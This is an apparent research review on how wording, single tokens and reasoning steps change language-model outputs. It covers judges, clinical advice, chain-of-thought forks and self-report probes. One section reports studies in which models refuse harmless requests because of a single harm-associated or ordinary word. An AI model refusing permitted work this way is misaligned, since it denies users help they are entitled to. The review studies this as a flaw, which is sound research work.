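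The comparison with identical runs also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples. Subasic and colleagues kept it near zero. At 0.7, five runs with identical instructions agreed with a kappa of 0.39, so at that setting a judge's randomness alone would cause about as much disagreement as the rewording did.

Some of the instability changed how models ranked against each other. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models by how correctly they answered factual questions. GPT-4o came anywhere from first to third depending on the wording of the instructions, and a Qwen model came anywhere from first to last. But in one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking never changed.

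*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence. The LLM judges read a record of what an AI agent did and a safety policy, then decide whether the behaviour was safe. The rewrites changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six properties, including how strict the policy was and what it exempted. Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which identical runs disagreed from the rate at which rewrites flipped the verdict. As a positive control, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

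| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra flips from equivalent policies | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all flipped on about 8% or 9% of cases before random flips were subtracted. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were random, while nearly all of Gemini's came from the rewriting. (Gemini's figure leaves out many malformed replies, and would be 26.6 points if they counted as flips.) Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1 points. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that moving them may make a different obligation stand out, even though the annotators accepted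 the rewrites as equivalent.

For any two judges, the cases on which both flipped were less than a fifth of those on which at least one did. If the rewrites had changed what the policy required, different judges should have tended to flip on the same cases. The low overlap suggests that most of the extra flips come from quirks of each model.

In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the lenient policy caused more than four times as many flips as the equivalent policies for every judge, and almost all of them went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra flips from equivalent wording. It is only one model, but its result makes it risky to assume that current frontier models are as unstable as small ones.

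### Rewritten clinical cases

Whether two wordings mean the same thing is harder to judge in medicine, where a patient's tone may be a clue. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this using doctors' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote clinical cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the description more emotional or more hesitant. Ten physicians provided 7,356 annotations on whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Three physicians assessed each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case.

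Gourabathina and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the majority of physicians recommended the same thing before and after the rewrite. On these, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2 points of accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B lost about 3.5 each, and MedGemma-27B lost 1.3. The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is a poor comparison because the researchers had chosen cases on which the physicians were stable.

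An unchanged recommendation also doesn't prove that the meaning was unchanged. A more anxious description might make a doctor slightly more worried without changing a yes-or-no decision, while a model could respond to the same information by changing its recommendation. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also didn't compare their edits with paraphrases that changed the text by a similar amount, so the losses don't show that gender or tone was responsible. Yang and colleagues found almost no effects beyond paraphrasing in a dataset from an earlier study led by Gourabathina. The safer reading is that some models' medical advice depends on how someone describes the patient, for reasons that are still unclear. The losses are changes in average accuracy, so they may understate how many recommendations changed.

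### One word and a refusal

A single word can change whether a model refuses a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (November 2026) took requests that Qwen3.5-4B sometimes refused and inserted one unrelated word associated with harm. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model which word had got into the text by accident. In the cases where it named the right word with a probability above 90%, the insertion raised the refusal rate by 31 percentage points when the word came at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end.

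So the model could identify the word as out of place and still refuse more often because of it. Its confidence in naming the word was unrelated to the size of the effect when the word came at the start or in the middle, and only weakly related when it came at the end. This is some of the most direct evidence that recognising a word as irrelevant doesn't stop it from affecting the answer. However, the model was told there was an accidental word only in the separate conversation, not when it was answering the request. Without that hint, it isn't obviously wrong for a model to treat a strange word as part of what the user wants.

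The second experiment avoids that problem because the word belongs in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that models mistakenly refused and replaced one ordinary word with a synonym not associated with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning had not changed. Across eight models, the replacement reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an inert word instead changed them by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error for every model.

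The inert word serves as a control, like Yang and colleagues' matched paraphrase, and shows that the drop didn't come merely from editing the prompt. But the researchers chose the other word because they had already identified it as a likely cause of the refusal, so the drop of 3 to 28 points doesn't measure the effect of replacing a random word with a synonym. Most words in these prompts may well have as little effect as the control words.

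### Deleting words that seem empty

Deleting a word that seems to carry no meaning might also change a model's answer. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the" and "and") from two benchmarks and tested four small models on both. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose.

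When Razzhigaev and colleagues removed stopwords, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. When they removed only punctuation, it fell to 41.9%. Some loss from removing stopwords is expected, since words like "in" and "on" often affect what a sentence says. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o delete only the stopwords and punctuation that it could remove without changing the meaning. The score still fell, to 40.3%. On BABILong, Mistral-7B's score fell from 37.3% to 31.2% after GPT-4o's deletions, slightly below the 31.4% it scored with all stopwords and punctuation removed.

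On BABILong, deleting only the stopwords and punctuation GPT-4o selected hurt two of the four models more than deleting all of them, though a careful selection should do less damage. The differences are small enough to be noise, but GPT-4o may also have deleted tokens it should have kept, especially in long texts. It was told that if removing all the stopwords and punctuation would change the meaning, it should remove those that contributed least, which didn't limit it to those that contributed nothing. The results show that GPT-4o's approval didn't make a deletion safe for other models, but they don't show that the deleted tokens carried no meaning.

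Razzhigaev and colleagues' explanation is that models use these tokens to store information about the preceding text. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the earlier words from the hidden states of a single token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and from determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. So the hidden state at a comma can hold a lot of information beyond the comma's meaning, but the reconstruction doesn't show whether the model depends on that information.

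Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, and then replaced selected hidden states with zeros. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the states at full stops and question marks, and stayed high when they kept only those states. The same was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma. Storage at punctuation marks therefore can't be a general explanation for why deletions hurt performance. Deletions may instead hurt performance because text without articles or commas is unlike most of what the models learned from.

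### Judging wordings equal and answering them differently

In Subasic and colleagues' study, two models rated reworded grading instructions as largely similar but did not grade consistently under them. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 helped to check the rewordings, and gave pairs of them average similarity scores of 79% and 81%. When the same models worked as judges in the experiment, their grades under the different wordings agreed with kappas of only 0.42 and 0.47. The comparison is rough, because a high similarity score doesn't quite mean that a model judged two wordings equivalent, and the figures are averages rather than results for individual prompts.

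Even a model that judged synonyms perfectly could answer two equivalent wordings of a question differently. A model asked to compare two wordings has both in its input, but when it answers a question it has only one, and no step checks how it would have answered the other. Each wording produces a slightly different hidden state, and when two answers have nearly equal scores, even a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

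A flip is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood the words, and better evidence that its judgement that two wordings are equivalent doesn't control its answers. People have a milder version of the same problem. Earlier studies that Subasic and colleagues cite found that rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators by about 0.1, even when they confirmed that the task was the same.

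To predict when a synonym will change its answer, a model would need to know how close it is to giving a different answer and how far that synonym would push it. Knowledge of English doesn't supply either, because both are facts about the model. The model's probabilities might help show how close it is, since an answer at 51% is easier to overturn than one at 95%. The effect of a synonym is harder to predict, and the model's explanation of which words drove its decision may not help. Zhang and colleagues instead used hidden states to find words that were likely to matter, then tested those words by replacing them and counting the refusals.

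## Which words in a model's own text change what follows

Most of the experiments so far changed words that someone else had given to the model. But a model also reads its own words as it writes. To test directly for an outcome effect, researchers replace one of its tokens with another that the model could easily have written, and look at what it writes next. If the rest of the text changes a lot, the original token is called a forking token.

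### Measuring a fork

In the experiment, researchers take one complete response from the model, cut it off just before a token, and add either the original token or a likely alternative. The model then finishes each version many times by random sampling. Two continuations of the same text can easily end in different answers, so researchers compare how often each final answer comes up after each token instead of relying on a single pair.

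Let pₖ be the share of continuations that end in answer k after one token, and qₖ the share after the other. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose the answer is "yes" in 70% of the continuations after one word and "no" in 30%, while after the other word it is "yes" in 20% and "no" in 80%. The distance is then ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

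Some studies instead compare the answers just before and just after the model picks its token. The size of the same fork then depends on which word the model wrote, and the fork can be hard to detect if it wrote the likelier one. Say the model gives the first word a probability of 80% and the second 20%, and the chance of a "yes" is 70% after the first word and 20% after the second. Before the model picks, the chance of a "yes" is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Writing the first word raises that to 70%, a distance of 0.1, while writing the second lowers it to 20%, a distance of 0.4.

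### Forks at punctuation and small words

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced this method and applied it to GPT-3.5. They used 30 items from each of seven tasks, ranging from arithmetic problems to story writing. At every token they tried each alternative that had a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations of each, which took about a million tokens per response. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of answers. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, 63% of responses had at least one such change. The figure was 43% for multiple-choice exam questions, about 30% for three other tasks, 7% for stories and zero for puzzles about coin flips.

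Some forks came where a reader would expect them. GPT-3.5 was asked to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972, and its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then it wrote "Mia", the start of the wrong name Mia Sara, and from that token on its answers were concentrated on Mia Sara.

Other forks are harder to explain from the words themselves. In a problem about energy use, the model had written "weekly consumption" and could continue with an opening parenthesis or "by". The most common answer was $3,528 after the parenthesis and $504 after "by". The first figure is exactly seven times the second, so the branches presumably differ over whether to multiply by the days of the week, although neither token has anything to do with that step. Both answers were wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start of the response but had since dropped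 out.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a response reaches its end without the model sampling an alternative that greatly shifts the answers. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks, which would make GPT-3.5's answers very fragile, but these figures are hard to trust. The estimate for coin flips was 20%, although the other analysis found no sudden changes there. The formula printed in the paper would also make the chance of having avoided such a shift rise over the course of a text, when it should fall.

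Sampling noise can also make tokens seem to matter when they don't. With 30 continuations per token and evenly split answers, two tokens that make no difference will look about 0.1 apart on average. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis with 200 continuations, on 100 exam questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. Most of the small fluctuations turned out to be noise, since they shrank with the number of samples at almost exactly the rate that chance predicts. Without that noise, the distribution of answers stayed level or drifted slowly, with occasional sharp jumps. 35 questions had a jump above 0.15, and 21 had one above 0.20. For these models, most tokens barely affect the final answer and a few affect it a lot, though the level stretches can still contain unlikely alternatives that would have led to a different answer.

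Sometimes a common token starts a continuation that leaves out part of the problem. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from Llama-3.2-3B. In the first, Aku invites four friends to a party and all five children share 75 cookies. After "There are 4 friends", the model gave a comma a probability of 20% and "invited" 16%. With the comma, it divided the cookies among four children and answered 18. With "invited", it went on to add Aku and correctly answered 15. In the second, a full stop after "$20 to copy" led the model to include the cost of copying only one manuscript instead of ten. In the third, starting with "The" instead of "Each" led it to count the hours in only one week of a 24-week course.

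Liu and colleagues rightly call these cases illustrations rather than a causal analysis. They produced the better branches by damping a component of the hidden state that favours frequent tokens, and they kept damping it for the rest of the response, so the single token may not explain all of the improvement. The frequent token is also not reliably the worse choice. Across 1,536 problems, the same damping corrected 66 answers and made 39 correct answers wrong.

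The comma and the parenthesis probably matter because they affect what can follow. After "There are 4 friends invited", it is natural to mention the host, while after a comma the sentence moves on to the cookies. So none of these forks is a choice between synonyms. The alternatives were tokens the model was likely to produce, and neither study of forking paths separated those that would have kept the meaning from those that would have changed it. The results therefore show that a single token can have a large effect on the outcome, but not that a choice between words like "big" and "large" often does.

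### From tokens to sentences

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so testing every token takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested sentences instead. For each of ten difficult maths problems, they had a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place.

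Often T says much the same as S, and then the comparison gives little information about whether S mattered. They therefore kept only the cases where T differed in meaning, and defined the importance of S as

importance(S) = D[ p(answer | T, where T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. They turned each sentence into a vector with a separate model and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for all pairs. This is a rough filter, because "So it has 19 bits" and "So it has 20 bits" would probably get very similar vectors although they contradict each other. It also excludes rewordings on purpose, so the importance scores measure what a sentence contributes rather than how the model phrased it.

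Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier steps, had the most influence on the answer, while sentences that carried out calculations had less. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with the quick but wrong argument that five digits of four bits each make 20. In the thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

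In a simpler test, researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer immediately. Calculations then appear most important instead, because the answer only becomes available once the model has done the arithmetic. But after choosing a plan, the model would usually do that arithmetic anyway, so the calculation is necessary but involves little choice. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a sentence can most easily change the answer. On easier problems, even planning sentences may matter much less.

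### Taking words out of finished reasoning

Resampling lets the model write something else after the change. Researchers can also keep the rest of the text fixed and remove the information in one token, which measures how much the model relies on that token when it reads its finished reasoning. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, define two scores of this kind. For a question x, a chain of thought c, the correct answer a and the hidden states hᵢ of token i,

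necessity(i) = log P(a | x, c) − log P(a | x, c with hᵢ set to zero)

sufficiency(i) = log P(a | x, hᵢ alone) − log P(a | x)

The researchers measure a token's necessity by erasing its hidden states and checking how much less likely the correct answer becomes. They measure its sufficiency by giving the model the question without any reasoning, inserting only that token's hidden states, and checking how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

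On 100 chains of thought from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the necessity and sufficiency rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens on each list had an overlap of 0.28, about what random selection would give. In a problem about spending $120, necessity scores were highest for figures such as $4, 30 and $120, while sufficiency scores were highest for tokens related to buying, spending and equality. A token can therefore be important because the model's answer suffers without it, or because it can supply part of the answer by itself, and tokens that are important in one sense often aren't in the other. Neither score quite measures an outcome effect as defined here, because setting hidden states to zero is a more drastic change than writing a different word.

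Much of the prose in a finished chain of thought is unnecessary for reading off the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B reason about competition maths problems, altered the reasoning, and then had the model complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is".

| Change to the finished reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9% |
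| Every letter deleted | 90.0% |
| Every letter deleted and lines shuffled | 83.3% |
| Answer masked wherever it appears | 73.3% |
| Every letter and every copy of the answer deleted | 58.7% |
| All digits masked | 0.0% |

The first few rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the finished reasoning usually states the answer, often several times, and the model only has to find it. In the row without letters or answer, the model had only bare equations and still got 58.7% right, so it must have worked out or inferred many of the answers from the remaining numbers. Words matter more in other fields. When Chen and colleagues shuffled all the words in the reasoning of a different model, OLMo-3.1-32B, its score on maths hardly changed, but its score on programming problems fell from 55.9% to 0.25%.

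The prose could still affect the model while it was writing. The sentence that proposed converting 66666 to decimal contains nothing the model would need once it had reached 19, but without it the model would often have finished with 20. The effect of step order also depends on how the text is used. Shuffling lines lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by less than half a point when it read off its answer, but shuffling the steps in training text eliminated the benefit of training in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

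### Rewording the reasoning midway

In the experiments that come closest to changing only the wording, researchers rewrite part of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used problems that all nine of their models had solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, altered it in one of seven ways, and sampled eight continuations. A model passed if at least five of the eight were correct.

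Most models recovered well even from false statements. On a set of logic problems, QwQ-32B still gave the correct answer 99.8% of the time after one inserted wrong step and 99.1% after five. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did so only 63.4% and 45.6% of the time. For the stronger models, an inserted error clearly changed the content of the text that followed but had almost no effect on the final answer, usually because they wrote something like "Wait, no" and corrected it.

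Paraphrasing lowered scores on the maths problems more than any of the false or irrelevant insertions did, though scores mostly stayed high. A second model reworded all the reasoning so far and was told to preserve all the information. The rewording removed most expressions of doubt, which appeared in about 15% of sentences in normal reasoning, 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote after it. After a paraphrase, seven of the nine models wrote shorter chains of thought, some about 60% shorter, while the other two wrote far longer ones.

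The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover and that paraphrasing suppresses it. One of their experiments modestly supports this. Adding the single word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the pass rate on logic problems by 3 percentage points on average. Adding it after an early digression onto an unrelated topic raised the rate by 20.5 points.

The paraphrases may have changed more than the wording. von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrased chains of thought with the originals in each field, and it judged 93% equivalent in maths, 92% in logic and 98% in science. The discrepancies sometimes involved lost nuances in intricate arguments, so unfaithful paraphrases could explain part of the drop in maths. The paraphrase also replaced the whole text so far, while the other changes affected only the latest step, so its larger effect may partly reflect the amount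 of text that changed. Finally, a judge that looks for the same facts and steps will accept a paraphrase that omits "Hmm, maybe there's a simpler way", even though that remark can prompt the model to look for one.

A supplied paraphrase may also affect the results simply because it is unlike the model's own writing. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, avoided this problem by comparing responses that the models wrote themselves. They sampled many responses to the same question from each of 25 models and paired a short one with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. On a maths benchmark, the longer versions from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate, which is practically no difference. The longer versions from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were 1.9 points more accurate. In those models,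 the extra text in successful longer versions was more likely to check or test a result. Restating and elaborating made no difference in any group.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid did rewrite the reasoning, and checked that the short and long versions contained the same facts, operations and intermediate values. The longer versions typically improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points, though many individual results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both experiments suggest that once the reasoning includes the plan and the checks, other wording choices usually have little effect on accuracy. Many individual answers can still change from right to wrong or from wrong to right and largely cancel out in the average, as they did with reworded inputs.

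### Why neither word class nor surprisal finds the forks

Forks occur in every class of word. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which a model compares two values from financial accounts, and its verdict depends on three content choices: "transferred" or "financial", "2024" or "2023", and "different" or "consistent". In competition maths, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that the most common forking tokens are symbols such as "x", "=" and "5". It also reports that 83% of the forks on one set of problems came in the middle of a key step or right after one.

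A token's position matters more than its class. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that explores alternative continuations, never branches at certain brackets, spaces and formatting symbols, because alternatives there rarely lead to anything meaningfully different. This is a sensible way to save computation, but such a rule could easily have missed the parenthesis after "weekly consumption".

Surprisal is a more popular shortcut, usually in the form of entropy, H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), which is the average surprisal of the tokens the model could write at a given point. Some researchers use "forking token" for any token at a high-entropy position. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) describes earlier work in which about 20% of tokens in chains of thought had high entropy, mostly connectives such as "wait" and "thus", and training on those tokens alone worked as well as training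 on all of them. But *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that studies don't agree on whether high entropy marks real forks or just uncertainty.

A word's surprisal doesn't always match how much the word changes the text that follows. If a model gives "so" and "thus" a probability of 50% each, either word has a surprisal of 1 bit, though the rest of the text may be the same after both. If it gives "4" a probability of 95% and "5" the rest, writing "4" has a surprisal of only 0.07 bits, though writing "5" might have ruined the calculation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* constructs a similar case, in which total entropy is higher where the model is choosing a connective than where the content is undecided, even though uncertainty about content is 16 times greater at the second point. Conversely, according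 to *ARES* (2025), words like "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they mark a major turn in the reasoning.

Choosing tokens by surprisal also works badly. Zhao and colleagues shortened chains of thought by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, then trained models on the result. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths fell by 2.4% when the score combined necessity and sufficiency, and by 29.2% when the score was surprisal. In a smaller model, the surprisal method kept words like "therefore" and "so" but only a third of the numbers, while the combined score kept three quarters of the numbers. This comparison measures a training effect, since the models learned from the shortened text, but it shows that unexpected tokens and useful tokens are often different.

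*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses entropy only to narrow down the candidates, then replaces each one and has the model write the rest of the sentence again. The second step is hard to avoid because finding a fork means comparing the texts that follow different tokens, and a single response contains only one of them. The clearest forks come where the answer is still open and the next token commits the model to a fact, a number, a plan or a decision to check its work. "Wait", a digit or a comma can each do that, depending on the sentence.

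## Whether models register what matters in a text and can report it

A researcher finds a fork by sampling many continuations, but a model writing an answer has only the text so far. Its activations could still contain an estimate of which parts of that text matter. If they do, a probe should be able to read the estimate, and the model might be able to report it when asked. Few studies test both probes and self-reports on the same text.

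### Probes for important reasoning steps

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They had each model solve maths problems, kept the chains of thought that led to correct answers, and split them into steps of roughly one sentence. A step counted as important if the model could not reach the correct answer without it.

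Removing a single step rarely had that effect, and neither did paraphrasing one, because the rest of the chain usually contained enough for the model to recover. Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed many steps at once and looked for a short core that still worked. The core had to pass two tests. For sufficiency, they added a phrase such as "So the answer is" after the remaining steps, sampled five answers, and required at least four to be correct. For attainability, they checked that the remaining steps T were something the model might plausibly write:

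attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full chain)]

PPL is perplexity, which rises with a text's average surprisal per token. The score is 1 if T is as predictable as the full chain, and 0 if it is as unexpected as the correct answer given immediately after the problem. The researchers required a score of at least 0.8. Without this test, the sentence "The answer is 12" could count as a complete chain of reasoning.

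They also discarded problems that the model could usually solve without reasoning, deleted steps that gave away the answer, and cut each chain off once it contained enough to reach the answer. Then they removed steps greedily, starting with the one ranked least important and putting a step back if the rest failed either test. They used three rankings. One came from the model's gradients, which estimate how much a small change to one step would alter the probabilities of later ones. Another came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, and the third was random.

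The cores contained on average 18% to 31% of the steps when found using gradients, 22% to 33% using a random order, and 31% to 43% using Gemini's ranking. Gemini's ranking did worse than the random order for every model on both sets of problems. The gradients did better than the random order in nine of ten comparisons (all but OLMo 3 on one set), but never by more than about 4 points. Since a random order produces cores nearly as short as the gradients do, many chains probably contain several possible cores, and a step can be essential to one but absent from another.

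Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones using each step's activations. They labelled steps in the final core as important and steps they had ruled out at the start using gradients as removable, and left the steps in between unlabelled. With equal numbers of important and removable steps, the probes were right 80% to 84% of the time. Activations at one step can't depend on anything after it, so the probes detected that a step was important before the model had written the steps that would rely on that step. They correctly classified "Let's analyze region." as removable and "Let's compute vectors." as important, although both sound like filler. When the researchers computed a step's activations without the preceding reasoning, accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points.

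Gemini was right at most 60% of the time on steps of the same two kinds, even when it was given the whole chain, including the later steps that the probes did not have.

Both the labels and the probes depended on the models' internals, so the probes might have learned a quirk of the gradients. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random removal order. The new probes were still right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for probes trained on meaningless labels, which largely rules out that explanation. The figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers report each probe's best result during training and apparently allowed steps from the same chain in both the training and test sets.

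The comparison with Gemini is less convincing, because the probes learned from many labelled steps and Gemini was given no examples. Gemini also had to judge something different from what the labels measured. It was asked whether the later sentences would still have logical support without the step, but the labels depended on whether the model would still get the answer right, which it can sometimes do even when its reasoning has a gap. A small text classifier trained on the labels did better than Gemini but worse than the probes.

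Gemini hadn't written the text either, and nobody asked the five models that had. But authorship may not matter much. When one model read another's chain of thought, a probe trained on the reader's activations predicted the author's labels about as well as a probe trained on the author's own. The reader had only the text, so the text must contain the information. This weakens Nikankin and colleagues' suggestion that access to the text is probably not enough. It also means the probes aren't evidence of self-knowledge, since any capable reader's activations seem to contain the same signal. Because the probes average over all the tokens in a sentence, they can't show whether a model registers which word matters.

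Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, came closer to asking the model that wrote the text. They used resampling to measure how much each step in a solution changed Qwen3-1.7B's chance of reaching its original final answer. In one solution, two steps suggested looking for a mistake. The first made no difference, while the second, which questioned the coordinates of one point, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Only about 2% of all steps had a clear effect.

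Four models then rated the steps from the text, including Qwen3-1.7B, which had written them and now had its thinking mode on. Larger models gave better ratings, and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, had no visible advantage from having written the steps. Even the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training helped with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where scores reached about half of that maximum, partly because the decisive step was often the final answer itself. For correct solutions, scores reached only 10% to 20% of the maximum.

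These results don't contradict the 80% accuracy of Nikankin and colleagues' probes, because rare events are much harder to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps matter, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of the important steps and 80% of the others. It will flag 16 important steps and 196 unimportant ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. The probes were tested on an easier task, with equal numbers of important and removable steps and no borderline cases.

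### What summaries keep and what models rate as important

A summary with a word limit shows what a model treats as important without anyone having to ask. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes and colleagues, 2025) used such summaries to compare the behaviour of 13 models with their stated opinions about what is important. The models summarised abstracts of clinical trials, related-work sections of papers on language processing, discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts. Each summary had a target length of 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 words.

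GPT-4o wrote questions that most documents of a given kind answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?", and the researchers reduced them to between 10 and 21 for each kind. Another model answered every question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. The score of question t in summary s is the share of those claims, A_t, that the summary supports:

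f(t, s) = (1/|A_t|) Σ e(a, s)

Here e(a, s) is 1 if an entailment classifier labels summary s as supporting claim a, and 0 if not. A question that scores well even in short summaries is more salient than one that scores well only at 200 words. For clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition it treated scored well even in 10-word summaries, while the study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

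Trienes and colleagues also had the models rate each question's importance from 1 to 5. The models did this five times, with the questions in a different order each time. Human experts rated the questions once on the same scale. The table gives rank correlations for six of the models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Model | Its ratings with each other | Its ratings with its own summaries | Its ratings with experts' ratings |
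|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average of all models | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

By contrast, the priorities in repeated sets of summaries correlated at 0.98 on average, but a baseline that filled its summaries at random still reached 0.92. Averaging over many documents makes almost any method look consistent.

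Noise explains part of the gap between ratings and summaries. Two measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ can't be expected to correlate above √(r₁ × r₂), even if they measure the same thing. For GPT-4o, that limit is √(0.76 × 0.98), or about 0.86. Dividing its correlation of 0.50 by this limit gives 0.58, which is still far below 1.

The summary scores may also be a poor measure of what the models treat as important. Trienes and colleagues used the 200-word summaries for these correlations, but the average trial abstract has only 290 words, so a summary of that length needs to omit little. A question whose answer contains many details can also score low even when the summary includes the main one. For example, a question about significant statistical results received an average rating of 4.0 from a model and 5.0 from the experts, but scored only 2.5 on the same scale in the summaries.

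The models also weren't asked to predict their own summaries. They rated how important each question is, following instructions similar to the experts'. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the experts' about as well as with its own summaries, as one would expect if it answered from general knowledge of the field. So the ratings predict the models' behaviour poorly, but they don't prove that the models would fail if asked directly to predict what they will keep.

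The newest of these models dates from August 2024, and the stronger ones generally did better, so the gap may have narrowed since. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) had GPT-4o and seven newer models answer 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, under different length limits. Even with 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the arguments on a standard list. All eight gave more emphasis to libertarian arguments on social questions and left-wing ones on economic questions. Newer models therefore have clear and shared priorities too, but the study measured these from the responses instead of asking the models about them.

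### Access to one's own word preferences

A model could give accurate answers about its own preferences simply because they are the usual ones. To show special access, often called privileged access, its answers must match its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence could. Song and colleagues tested this in the study that found only weak agreement between models' probabilities and their answers about grammar. They also ran an experiment on word choice. For a text C and two possible next words, they measured a model's preference in two ways:

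direct preference = log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C)

stated preference = log P("1" | question) − log P("2" | question)

Song and colleagues asked each model which of two numbered words continues the text better, and averaged the result over both orders of the words. If model A has special access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match model B's. But A would also match itself better than it matches a very different model simply because the two have different habits. The researchers therefore controlled for how similar each pair of models was. Their closest comparisons used versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

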